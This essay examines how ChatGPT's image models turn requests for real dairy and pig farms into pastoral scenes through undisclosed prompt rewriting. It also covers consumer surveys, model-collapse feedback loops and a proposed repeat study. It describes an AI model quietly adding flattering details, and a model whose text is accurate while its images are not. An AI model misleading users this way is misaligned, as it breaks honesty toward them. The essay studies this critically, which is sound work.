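Their preferences are clearer. Zühlsdorf, Kühl and Spiller (2014), in *Marketingtrend Weidemilch* ("Pasture milk, a marketing trend"), report on an online survey of 1,009 German consumers, with quotas for age, sex, education and place of residence. When asked what mattered most when they bought milk, 51.5% ranked grazing first or second, and 31.6% ranked a low price that high. The support for grazing is striking, even though people tend to understate in surveys how much they care about price when shopping.

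The respondents also had a demanding idea of grazing. About 81% would allow the label "pasture milk" if the cows were outside day and night in summer. Only 28% would allow it if they were outside for six hours a day, which was the Dutch standard, and over 40% weren't sure. Zühlsdorf and colleagues concluded from the many undecided answers that opinions on grazing hadn't settled. Pictures can probably influence unsettled opinions more easily, though the survey didn't test that.

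*Consumer Attitudes in Germany towards Different Dairy Housing Systems*, by Weinrich, Kühl and colleagues, also analyses a 2013 survey of 1,009 German consumers. This is almost certainly the same survey as in the German article, whose three authors are among this paper's four, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### What happens when people see a farm

After the quiz, the Canadian cyclists toured the farm, which belongs to UBC and keeps about 500 Holsteins. They walked through a calf barn and a free-stall barn at their own pace, and graduate students answered questions at eight stations. Many people in farming think the public objects to modern methods out of ignorance and would object less after seeing them. Ventura and colleagues wanted to give this view a fair chance, so they had chosen a farm that the dairy industry regarded as a good one.

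The visitors' median quiz score rose from three out of five to four, and most of those who changed their answer about calves switched to the right one. But their opinion of the cows' lives improved in only 12 cases, worsened in 16 and stayed about the same in 22. The difference between 12 and 16 could easily be due to chance.

Visitors whose opinion improved praised the staff's care, the plentiful food and the space. Those whose opinion worsened complained most about the lack of pasture. There was a pasture beside the barn, but the cows were inside that day. Many visitors were surprised at how early the calves were taken from their mothers. Very few people reversed their view completely, with two going from confident that dairy cows have a good life to not confident at all, and four going the other way.

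The study had no comparison group, and its questions were about dairy cows in general before the tour but about this farm's cows afterwards. Since 31 of the 50 participants thought the farm was better than others in the province, this switch probably made the visit look more reassuring than it was. The participants were also unlikely to be typical milk drinkers, since they were spending a summer day cycling between farms.

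*American and German attitudes towards cow-calf separation on dairy farms* sets out the two usual explanations for public criticism of farming: critics may lack knowledge, in which case education should reassure them, or they may have different values, in which case it won't. The tour suggests that both are partly right. A visit settled worries about rough handling and hunger, but seeing a clean barn won't persuade a visitor who thinks cows belong in a field.

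Photographs of farmed animals produce the emotions one would expect. Faunalytics' *Worth A Thousand Words?*, a summary written for animal advocates, describes an Italian study in which 835 adults looked at 11 photographs of cows, pigs, chickens and rabbits on intensive or extensive farms. For each photograph, they rated how strongly they felt ten emotions, such as anger, guilt, joy and hope, and judged the animals' welfare. The researchers dropped surprise and nostalgia from the analysis because they correlated poorly with the other emotions.

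Pictures of intensive farms provoked more negative emotions, especially among women, while pictures of extensive farms provoked more joy and hope. Intensively farmed pigs and rabbits upset people more than cows in similar pictures. If the same is true of generated pictures, showing pigs in a muddy field instead of a pen spares viewers more discomfort than showing cows in a meadow instead of a barn.

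The participants chose to take part, and 29% of them were under 25. The researchers also asked only about existing eating habits, so the study can't show whether a picture changes what people buy. More importantly for ChatGPT's pictures, a viewer could feel happy at the sight of a cow in a field without concluding that most cows live in fields.

People who get their information online aren't necessarily more complacent about dairy farming. In *Changing the frame*, a study of short written scenarios about separating cows and calves, people who had learned about dairy farming mainly from social media or mainstream news judged the scenarios more negatively than people who knew nothing about it. This is only a correlation, and people who already dislike dairy farming may follow more critical accounts. But it doesn't fit well with the idea that seeing images online every day makes everyone approve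 of dairy farming.

Researchers could test the effect of ChatGPT's pictures directly and cheaply, because Sheng and colleagues have made them public. They could randomly show people either the pictures of meadows from the reality prompt or the pictures of barns DALL-E 3 drew without the rewriting, with the same caption, and then ask them what share of American dairy cows spend most of their time on pasture. A third group that saw no picture would show what people already believed. Repeating the question a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

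### Milk cartons, children's books and AI

People had seen many romanticised depictions of farms before ChatGPT. Sentient's *How Ads for Meat, Milk and Eggs Sell You a Fantasy* places the red barns, green hills and smiling cartoon cows of food marketing beside photographs of real farms. It traces the red barn to nursery rhymes and stories such as *Charlotte's Web* and *Babe*. It also reports that the United States has 74.5 million pigs on about 56,000 farms, or some 1,300 per farm.

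Sentient is sympathetic to animal advocates, and the article's two main interviewees are a vegan-feminist writer and a photographer who documents factory farming. Its photographs include a dead turkey in a dumpster, which is as unrepresentative of an average day on a farm as a cartoon cow. The article describes what advertisements look like but doesn't measure their effect on shoppers. The same piece also appeared for a local audience as *Despite advertising, North Carolina's factory farms are not pretty places* (Scott-Reid, 2025).

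How much ChatGPT adds to this depends on what the user would otherwise have seen. If a teacher would have used a stock photograph of cows on grass, her pupils see much the same picture and are no worse informed. If she would have found a photograph of a free-stall barn, they see a meadow instead of an accurate picture. Nobody has published a count of how often each happens.

Mint's article on rewilding gives some support to the view that AI mostly repeats existing images. The generated landscapes had no people or buildings, and the rewilding projects' own publicity pictures had few. Mint adds that images shaped people's view of nature long before computers. Daniel Defoe, touring Britain in the 1720s, found the Lake District barren and wild.

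Shoppers know that a dairy wants to sell them milk, and the sceptical Brazilian interviewee discounted the pictures on milk cartons for that reason. A user who asks ChatGPT what most dairy farms really look like wants to know the answer and has no such reason to discount it. One more picture of a meadow probably changes little for an adult who has seen thousands of milk cartons, but the effect is likely to be larger for someone who is using ChatGPT as a reference book.

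Claims about harm from AI wildlife pictures have a similar gap. *El lado peligroso de la inteligencia artificial detrás de las falsas imágenes*, a news report in Argentina's *Ámbito*, quotes a Spanish zoologist who warns that pictures of tame-looking wild animals could lead people to approach real ones. His example is a woman in China who tried to get close to a snow leopard to photograph it. The report doesn't say that she had seen a generated picture of one, and people approached dangerous animals for photographs long before AI.

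### Would farmers lose the public's trust?

Sheng and colleagues think romanticised pictures could eventually hurt farmers. People associate pasture with health and care, and indoor housing with cruelty. When they find out that most animals live indoors, they may lose trust in both livestock farming and AI and eat fewer animal products. The researchers call this a potential "trust avalanche". The industry could lose its "social license to operate", the informal public acceptance a business needs besides its legal permits.

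In 2014, Zühlsdorf and colleagues gave German dairies similar advice about their marketing. They warned that selling "pasture milk" from cows that hardly grazed carried an incalculable risk of bad publicity, and recommended defining the term in a way that the main campaign groups would support. The advice appeared in a dairy trade magazine, so critics of farming aren't the only people who think flattering pictures can backfire.

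The prediction is plausible, but the farm tour supports only part of it. Some visitors thought less of the cows' lives after seeing a barn. On its own, that would be a reason for farmers to avoid showing people barns. The trust argument depends on people being more disappointed if they were misled first, which neither the tour nor the photograph study measured.

An experiment could compare people who see a picture of a meadow and then learn the truth about factory farming with people who only learn the truth. If the first group trusts farmers less, the researchers are right about the backlash. If both groups trust farmers equally, concealment only delays the loss of trust, and an industry might reasonably prefer the delay.

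Whom people blame also matters. Farmers had no part in GPT-4's rewritten prompts, whereas a dairy chooses the picture on its cartons, so someone who discovers that ChatGPT's farm was a fantasy might well be angrier with OpenAI than with farmers, unless they remember seeing the same kind of scene on milk cartons.

Farmers complain about inaccurate portrayals, though usually not about flattering ones. According to BNNVARA's columnist, the Dutch pig producers' organisation POV runs a hotline for reporting false facts about farming in advertising and teaching material, and asks for help in giving a more honest picture. The columnist doubts that POV means pictures like ChatGPT's happy pigs, and she is probably right.

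AGDAILY, a farm news site, has objected to AI pictures in emotional social media posts made to provoke outrage at an insult that never happened. One example was a popular Facebook image of pretty young farmworkers. These pictures exploit sympathy for farmers, but the site still considered them harmful because they were made up.

Generated pictures may also make people doubt real ones. Ámbito reports that when a camera in China recorded a tigress with five cubs, a rare sight, some users asked whether AI had made the images. A farm could dismiss an embarrassing photograph of its barn as a fake, and people might not believe a farmer's photograph of an unusually good one. Accurate pictures would then do less to correct the romanticised ones.

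### How the pictures could affect later models

The other fear concerns AI models themselves. Developers are running short of new material from the web and increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text or images made by AI. They often make this data on purpose, but some also gets into training sets by accident when developers collect material online. The loop that Sheng and colleagues describe would work like this:

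1. People generate pictures of farms and post them on websites and social media.
2. Search engines show these pictures to anyone looking for a dairy farm, and some of those people copy them to other pages.
3. Developers collect pictures and captions from the web, including the generated ones, and train a new model on them.
4. The new model learns that dairy farms have even more grass and even fewer barns, and its pictures go online too.

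The second step has already happened with baby peacocks. AI-generated pictures of the chicks, very pretty but almost nothing like real ones, spread so widely that they came to dominate Google's image results. Anyone who looked one up would most likely have seen a fake. Sheng and colleagues compare this "synthetic data spill" to an oil spill, and think subjects unfamiliar to most people are especially at risk.

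The case is less clear for farms than for baby peacocks. The generated peacock chicks replaced pictures that were presumably mostly accurate, whereas a search for farm animals already returned many pastoral scenes. There are also far more photographs of cows than of baby peacocks, so the same number of fakes would make less difference.

When a model's pictures alter the data that later models learn from, researchers call this a model-induced distribution shift. After enough rounds, it can lead to model collapse, in which the output becomes steadily more uniform and scenes that are rare in the training pictures disappear. Pigs in buildings could vanish from a model's output if most of the pictures it learned from showed pigs in mud, even though most American pigs live indoors.

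A rare scene can disappear by chance alone when a new model is trained on an older model's pictures. Suppose that 1% of the older model's farm pictures show a vet treating a calf, and that the new model learns only from a random 100 of its farm pictures. The probability that none of the 100 shows the vet is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. In that case the new model can't learn the scene, and neither can any model trained only on its output. With 1,000 pictures the probability falls to about 0.004%, so in large training sets only very rare scenes are at risk of being lost this way.

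Barns are more likely to disappear because something works against them in every round. Imagine, purely for illustration, that 40% of real photographs captioned "dairy farm" show the inside of a barn. Imagine also that barns are only half as common in the AI pictures people post as in the model's training data, either because of prompt rewriting or because people prefer to post pretty pictures. The first model, trained on photographs alone, then puts 20% barns online. What happens next depends on the later models' training data:

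| Share of posted AI pictures showing barns | Trained only on the previous model's pictures | Trained on the original photographs and all earlier AI pictures | Trained on 40% photographs and 60% pictures from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second model | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Third model | 5% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Fourth model | 2.5% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| Fifth model | 1.25% | 9.8% | 11.5% |

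The middle column shows what happens if each model adds as many pictures as there were original photographs. Keeping the photographs greatly slows the decline, but the share of barns still falls towards zero because the photographs make up less and less of the collection.

In the last column, real photographs always make up 40% of the training set, and the decline stops. Let *r* be the share of barns in photographs, *s* the share of AI pictures in the training set and *k* the fraction of barns that survives each round. If barns make up a share *b* of one model's pictures, they make up *k*[(1 − *s*)*r* + *sb*] of the next model's. With the numbers above, this settles at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or 11.4%. A steady supply of photographs prevents collapse in this example, but it doesn't restore the original 40% share of barns.

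Most of the drop in the last column comes from the halving, which takes the share from 40% to 20% before any AI pictures enter the training data. The feedback loop then removes about nine more points. If the halving stopped, the share would rise again under the same formula. Starting from 6% barns, roughly the result of the reality prompt, the next three models would show about 20%, 28% and 33%. In practice, recovery would be slower because old pictures of meadows stay online.

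The 60% in the example is the share of AI training data that Sheng and colleagues say was synthetic in 2024. That figure covers AI in general and isn't an estimate of how many farm pictures on the web are AI-generated. It also doesn't measure pollution, since synthetic data can improve a model, as machine-written captions did for DALL-E 3.

Developers of later image models might weaken the loop by using better captions. If a captioning model describes a generated picture as cows grazing beside a red barn, the caption is accurate and a new model learns nothing false from it. But a model trained on the same picture with the caption "a typical dairy farm" learns to connect those words with grass.

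DALL-E 3 drew pig farms fairly accurately when its prompts weren't rewritten, but the pictures that users saved and posted came from rewritten prompts. A later model trained on those pictures could learn to draw the muddy field even when nobody rewrites the prompt. Changing OpenAI's instructions to the language model that rewrites prompts wouldn't remove the pictures users have already posted.

*From Slop to Slop* (2026), an essay on the afterlife of images in AI, argues that models keep recycling scraped pictures into new output, so the old images are "never fully gone". It describes the general mechanism but doesn't measure it for any particular subject. Sheng and colleagues present this loop as a risk for farm pictures but don't report observing it. They didn't count generated farm pictures in search results or trace any into a training set.

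Someone could start checking now by saving the top few hundred image results for "dairy farm" every six months and counting how many are generated and how many show barns. A rise in generated pictures of meadows would establish the second step of the loop. It would be harder to show that these pictures had changed a later model, because developers seldom disclose their training images. But one could compare models trained before and after the rise, using short prompts that no language model had rewritten.

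## Newer ChatGPT image models and the proposed fixes

GPT-4o replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator about a month after the farm study went online. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), published on 25 March, announced that the change would start that day for free users and most paying ones, with the Enterprise and Edu plans to follow. IBTimes UK dates the switch to 10 April, which may be a later stage of the same rollout.

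No one seems to have published a test of how GPT-4o, or any later ChatGPT image model, draws farms. When asked what most dairy farms look like, ChatGPT might now draw a free-stall barn, or it might still draw a meadow nearly every time. The only evidence is indirect and comes from how OpenAI built the newer models and from studies of how they draw other subjects.

### From DALL-E 3 to Images 2.6

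| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | GPT-4o starts to replace DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | Developers get the same technology as gpt-image-1 |
| December 2025 | gpt-image-1.5 |
| 21 April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0, with an optional "thinking" mode |
| 12 May 2026 | DALL-E 3 leaves the API |
| 30 August 2026 | OpenAI retires the DALL-E GPT, a separate version of ChatGPT for making pictures |
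| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 |
| 4 November 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.6 |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI, which announced the API shutdown in its *Deprecation Reminder*. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* (2026) gives the dates of the two 2025 developer models, and CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) covers the launch of Images 2.6. The DALL-E GPT stayed available until August 2026, but according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* (2026), newer models had already replaced the technology behind it. Someone who opened it that summer was probably not using DALL-E 3.

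The biggest change in design came with GPT-4o. DALL-E 3 was a separate model that received a written description from GPT-4, whereas GPT-4o's image generator is part of the model that writes ChatGPT's text (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI advertised this as a way for the model to link knowledge from text and pictures.

That could help with farms, because a language model trained on text about free-stall barns no longer has to pass that information to another model in a short description. But GPT-4 was very likely trained on such text too, and it still described meadows, so better access to the facts doesn't guarantee that a model will use them.

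The thinking mode in Images 2.0 can also search the web and reason about a request before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says it can turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". A request for an accurate dairy farm might therefore lead ChatGPT to the USDA's housing figures, but it might equally lead to photographs of red barns. According to OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* (October 2026), thinking is available only on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, so a 14-year-old using a free account for a school report wouldn't have it.

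OpenAI also claims in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that content is more accurate in pictures that include real-world information, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention farming. With Images 2.6, developers can set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). OpenAI calls this setting "complexity" and recommends higher levels for pictures with many elements. More planning might make pictures of farms more realistic, or it might only improve the composition of an idealised scene.

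Any remaining error would now affect far more pictures. OpenAI's users were creating over 3 billion images a week in September 2026 and about 4 billion by November.

### Whether ChatGPT still rewrites requests

In 2026, more than a year after DALL-E 3 stopped being ChatGPT's default, OpenAI still rewrote image requests, at least for developers who used its conversational API. Its developer guide *Image generation*, which lists models up to gpt-image-2, says the main chat model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". OpenAI may have changed this for Images 2.5 or 2.6, but it hasn't announced a change.

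The guide's example is a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". Either animal could be wearing the scarf, and the rewritten version puts it on the otter. It also makes both animals "cute and friendly" and asks for a "warm, heartwarming style", neither of which the user requested. OpenAI's staff may have written the example by hand, so it is weak evidence of what the models usually do. But it shows what OpenAI regards as an improvement, and similar changes to a request for a picture of a cow would put the cow in a sunny field.

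Developers can read the rewritten text in a field named "revised_prompt". The help page for ChatGPT users doesn't mention rewriting, only that ChatGPT generates the image they describe. Since September, users have been able to share the prompt behind a picture so that others can make their own versions. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this shares the user's own words or the rewritten text, but anyone could find out by entering "A dairy farm", sharing the prompt for the picture and checking whether it contains added details, such as a meadow.

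According to OpenAI's guide, developers can use the Image API to make a single picture from one prompt, or the Responses API to make pictures within a conversation. The guide describes prompt rewriting for the Responses API, where a chat model comes between the developer and the image model. If the Image API doesn't rewrite prompts, two developers could send the same eight words to the same image model through different APIs and get different pictures of farms.

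The rewritten text may also be less useful than it used to be for explaining why a picture looks the way it does. DALL-E 3 followed the description it was given, so a researcher who saw the word "grazing" there could tell why the picture showed grass. A newer model can use the rest of the conversation and plan the scene itself, so it could still produce a romanticised picture from a plain description.

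### What studies of other subjects suggest

The closest parallel is the University of Aberdeen's study of AI images of "rewilded" British landscapes, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots drew much the same tidy valley. Some of the prompts were close to factual questions, such as "Can you produce an image of what rewilding in Scotland looks like?", which The Conversation quotes in an article republished by Mint. The pictures contained none of the wolves, lynx, bears or bison that people argue about. This suggests that asking what something looks like doesn't reliably get a realistic picture, whichever company made the chatbot.

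The article doesn't give the number of pictures or the version of each chatbot, so some of the ChatGPT pictures could have come from DALL-E 3. Rewilding is also a harder subject than dairy farming, because few people besides those promoting it have photographed it. DALL-E 3 could draw barns, and a newer model presumably can too.

*Myth-making machines*, a master's thesis at Lund University (Darge, 2025), definitely included a successor to DALL-E 3, GPT-4o. Darge analysed 960 pictures of the causes, impacts and solutions of climate change from GPT-4o and two rival models, Ideogram and Imagen. The pictures fell into six recurring stories, or "myths", most of which fitted ecological modernisation, the view that technology and better management can solve environmental problems without deep changes to society. When Darge then looked at counter-narratives, only GPT-4o could produce pictures that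 strongly challenged the mainstream view.

The thesis suggests that GPT-4o would draw conventional farms by default but depart from them when a user pushes it. Someone who asked for cows eating through headlocks in a concrete barn would probably get them, but that user already knows what a modern dairy looks like. The thesis doesn't show what happens when someone who doesn't know asks for an accurate picture. The comparison with farms is also imperfect, because the "right" picture of a climate solution depends on politics in a way that the share of cows on pasture doesn't.

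Another study found that newer models can refuse to stereotype people in text but still do it in images. *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical ‘gay,’ ‘straight’ or ‘criminal’* (KhudaBukhsh, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 1,002 AI-generated faces. When KhudaBukhsh and his students asked whether a person was gay or straight, the models refused to answer, explaining that nobody can tell from a face. When asked to make the same faces "look gay" or "look straight", GPT complied more than 70% of the time and Gemini more than 99%.

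The changes were systematic enough that a third AI system, tested on 14,131 of the altered faces, could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time. Both models also complied more than 97% of the time when asked to make people look as if they did or didn't have a criminal record.

A newer ChatGPT might similarly explain in text that most American dairy cows live indoors and then draw them on grass. That would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done it. The face study is only a partial comparison, because there is no accurate way to make someone "look gay", so a model that complies can hardly avoid a stereotype, whereas a model could show reasonably accurately what most American dairy farms look like. The models in the face study were also editing pictures they had been given, rather than drawing from nothing.

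Given these three studies, a plain request for "a dairy farm" probably still produces a meadow. The result of the reality prompt is much harder to predict. The newer models follow instructions better and some can look things up, so a figure below 94% wouldn't be surprising. But a fall to anything like the true American share would be surprising, because OpenAI was still rewriting prompts in 2026 and its own example of a good rewrite made an otter cuter.

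### A repeat test

Nobody can rerun the original experiment on OpenAI's API, because it no longer offers DALL-E 3. But Sheng and colleagues published their 4,800 pictures and their code, so another team could send the same 48 prompts to a current model and compare the results with the old pictures.

The work would be modest. GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, the fast version of Images 2.6, can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. At that speed, making 4,800 pictures one after another would take eight hours, and OpenAI's users now create that many in less than a second.

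Researchers would need to test both API routes, record the model's full name, date and settings, and save the rewritten prompts wherever OpenAI provides them. They could then classify the prompts as well as the pictures. If 90 of 100 rewritten prompts mention grazing, the language model is still adding the pasture. If the prompts are neutral and the pictures still show meadows, the cause is in the image generator or its planning. The old instruction not to rewrite the prompt is worth including, but OpenAI wrote it for DALL-E 3 and it may have no effect now.

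The ChatGPT app needs its own test, since few members of the public use an API. Each request should start a new conversation with saved memories switched off, because the newer models can use what the user said earlier. The team should use both free and paid accounts, and try the paid ones with and without thinking. Testing by hand would be slow, so they might limit it to the reality prompts. If the app and the API gave similar results, the text saved from the API could plausibly explain the app's pictures too.

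Prompts that name a country should count the most, because the images can be compared with a housing figure. New Zealand is particularly useful because a model that had simply learned to draw barns instead of meadows would look much improved on the American prompts but would get New Zealand badly wrong.

Two people should sort the pictures independently, without knowing which prompt or model produced them. They should also sort a sample of the old pictures, mixed in with the new ones. Otherwise a stricter rule about, say, pigs on straw could be mistaken for progress by OpenAI. Many people recognise DALL-E 3's glossy style, so the raters may guess the model, but they still wouldn't know which country or wording the pictures came from.

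Suppose that 80 of 100 new pictures for the unnamed-country dairy prompt show pasture, against 94 of 100 before. The drop is 14 percentage points. Treating both batches as 100 classifiable pictures, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 5 to 23 points. It excludes zero, so the improvement would almost certainly be real, though it could be small or quite large. The newer model would still draw pasture four times out of five. That would be far too often if the prompt had named the United States, where on average roughly 6% of milking cows are on pasture at any one time.

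A small improvement would be much harder to confirm. If 90 of the 100 new pictures showed pasture, the drop would be four points and the interval would run from about −3.5 to 11.5, so the model might not have changed at all. Even with unlimited new pictures, the uncertainty in the old figure would leave a margin of about 4.7 points either way, because the old batch can't be enlarged. This method could therefore never distinguish a four-point improvement from no change, though an improvement that small would hardly matter to users anyway.

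The team would also have to work quickly. OpenAI can retire image models with as little as three months' notice, so a paper that spends six months in review could easily describe a model that developers can no longer use. The scheduled shutdown date for gpt-image-1.5 and GPT Image 1 Mini, the model in the face study, was 1 December 2026. For gpt-image-2, it is 10 February 2027. The version of GPT-4o that Sheng and colleagues used for the first round of sorting is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so anyone who wants to repeat that step exactly has about six weeks.

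### Telling users, or showing them the text

Sheng and colleagues recommend that ChatGPT tell people in its app and on its website that it rewrites their prompts. This would cost OpenAI almost nothing, since one sentence on the help page would be enough, and there is no good argument against it. But it wouldn't achieve much, because few people read help pages before asking for a picture, and a user who knows that ChatGPT "may add detail" still doesn't know that it has added a meadow.

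Showing users the rewritten prompt would be more useful. OpenAI already sends it to developers, so ChatGPT could put it behind a button under each picture. Someone who had asked for the reality of most dairy farms would then read about Holsteins "grazing on lush green grass", as in the example in *guest speaker sky sheng*, and could see that ChatGPT had added the meadow. Teachers and journalists could check the prompt before using a picture.

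A button that reveals the rewritten prompt is better than a caption, because the text would be clutter for someone who only wanted a birthday card. Showing it would also help people get round OpenAI's rules, because they could see exactly how the system had changed a request for a picture of a celebrity and adjust their wording. But developers can already read the text, so hiding it from everyone else offers little protection.

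A more serious weakness is that many users wouldn't spot the error, because people who believe dairy cows live in fields will see nothing wrong with text that puts them there. If newer models set some details of the image after the rewriting, the text could also look neutral even when the picture isn't.

### Leaving accuracy requests alone

OpenAI could also stop rewriting prompts when the user asks for accuracy. In the farm study, this worked for the basic and typical prompts, but it remains untested for the reality prompt, the relevant one here.

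ChatGPT would first have to recognise such a request, which is difficult because "realistic" often means "like a photograph". In OpenAI's developer guide, the prompt for a cat hugging an otter is followed by "Now make it look realistic", which presumably asks for a photographic style. A rule triggered by the word "realistic" would leave many ordinary prompts unexpanded, and those users would lose the benefits of rewriting.

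Leaving the prompt unchanged doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate picture either. Given the basic prompt without rewriting, DALL-E 3 put most of New Zealand's cows in barns. Switching off the rewriting replaces the language model's tendencies with the image model's, which helps only if the image model's are more accurate for the country in question.

Keeping the prompt rewriting but changing its purpose would probably be better. When a user asks for the facts, the language model could be told to describe the most common housing in the country concerned instead of an attractive scene. This would use the only part of the system that can supply facts about free-stall barns, and keep the extra detail that image models need.

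### Depicting typical housing

Sheng and colleagues also want ChatGPT to provide more representative pictures of modern farming, especially for users who explicitly ask for them. This is the most direct remedy for the complaint, but it requires OpenAI to decide what is representative.

That decision would be easy for American dairy cows but harder in many other cases. A prompt may not name a country, the reference figures may be more than ten years old, and counting farms can give a different answer from counting animals. ChatGPT's image templates already let it ask follow-up questions, so it could resolve some of this by asking "Which country?" and "Is this for a story or for information?" Two questions would irritate somebody in a hurry, but they would be reasonable before a picture that is presented as accurate. The thinking mode could also look up a housing figure, but this would take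 longer and, for now, require a paid plan.

Most typical housing isn't graphic, though people worry that accurate pictures would be disturbing. A row of cows with their heads through metal bars may be dispiriting, but OpenAI's filters let DALL-E 3 draw it, and a child could see the same thing on a school visit to a farm. Gestation crates and battery cages are more upsetting, and a piglet having its tail cut is more upsetting still. Some ChatGPT users are teenagers, and OpenAI runs a separate version for them.

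A workable policy would be to show ordinary housing whenever someone asks for it, and to show injuries, slaughter and painful procedures only after a warning or a specific request. Pictures that showed the barns but left out the lame cows and docked tails would still be somewhat flattering, as DALL-E 3's indoor scenes were. But they would be much closer to the truth than a meadow, and the filters might not need to change.

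Farm groups could object that ChatGPT makes farms look bad, and campaigners could object that it makes them look too good. OpenAI might well prefer to avoid both complaints by having ChatGPT draw pasture. A picture with its source attached, such as a USDA survey and its year, would be easier to defend to either side.

If OpenAI makes only one change, it should tell the rewriting model to put accuracy before attractiveness when a user asks for accuracy. Next, it should add a button that shows the rewritten prompt. It could leave its handling of vague prompts unchanged.

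### OpenAI's response and the rules on AI

OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the study, and IBTimes UK's article includes no comment from the company. OpenAI also hasn't announced any of these changes for farm pictures.

OpenAI's published safety work on images is mostly about other dangers. For Images 2.5, the company identified "heightened realism" as a new challenge because it could make deepfakes of real people, places or events more convincing. The same realism would make a false picture of a farm more convincing, since a photorealistic meadow is easier to mistake for evidence than one in DALL-E 3's glossy style. OpenAI adds metadata and invisible watermarks to its pictures, but these show only that a picture is AI-made, not that it misrepresents where cows are kept.

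The Montréal Declaration, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the EU's final code of practice for general-purpose AI all refer to animals or other sentient beings. Sheng and colleagues wrote before the code came out in 2025, so their complaint that the EU had dropped the subject is now slightly too pessimistic.

None of these texts would require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT depicts dairy farms. All three are voluntary and address harm to animals, which a misleading picture can cause only indirectly, by changing what people believe and then what they buy or vote for. Nobody has yet measured that effect. A company could list the risk, judge it to be small and still comply with the code. The demand for accuracy rests more firmly on the transparency principles that Sheng and colleagues also cite, because a user who asked for an accurate picture and got a romanticised one has grounds for complaint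 whether or not animals matter morally.
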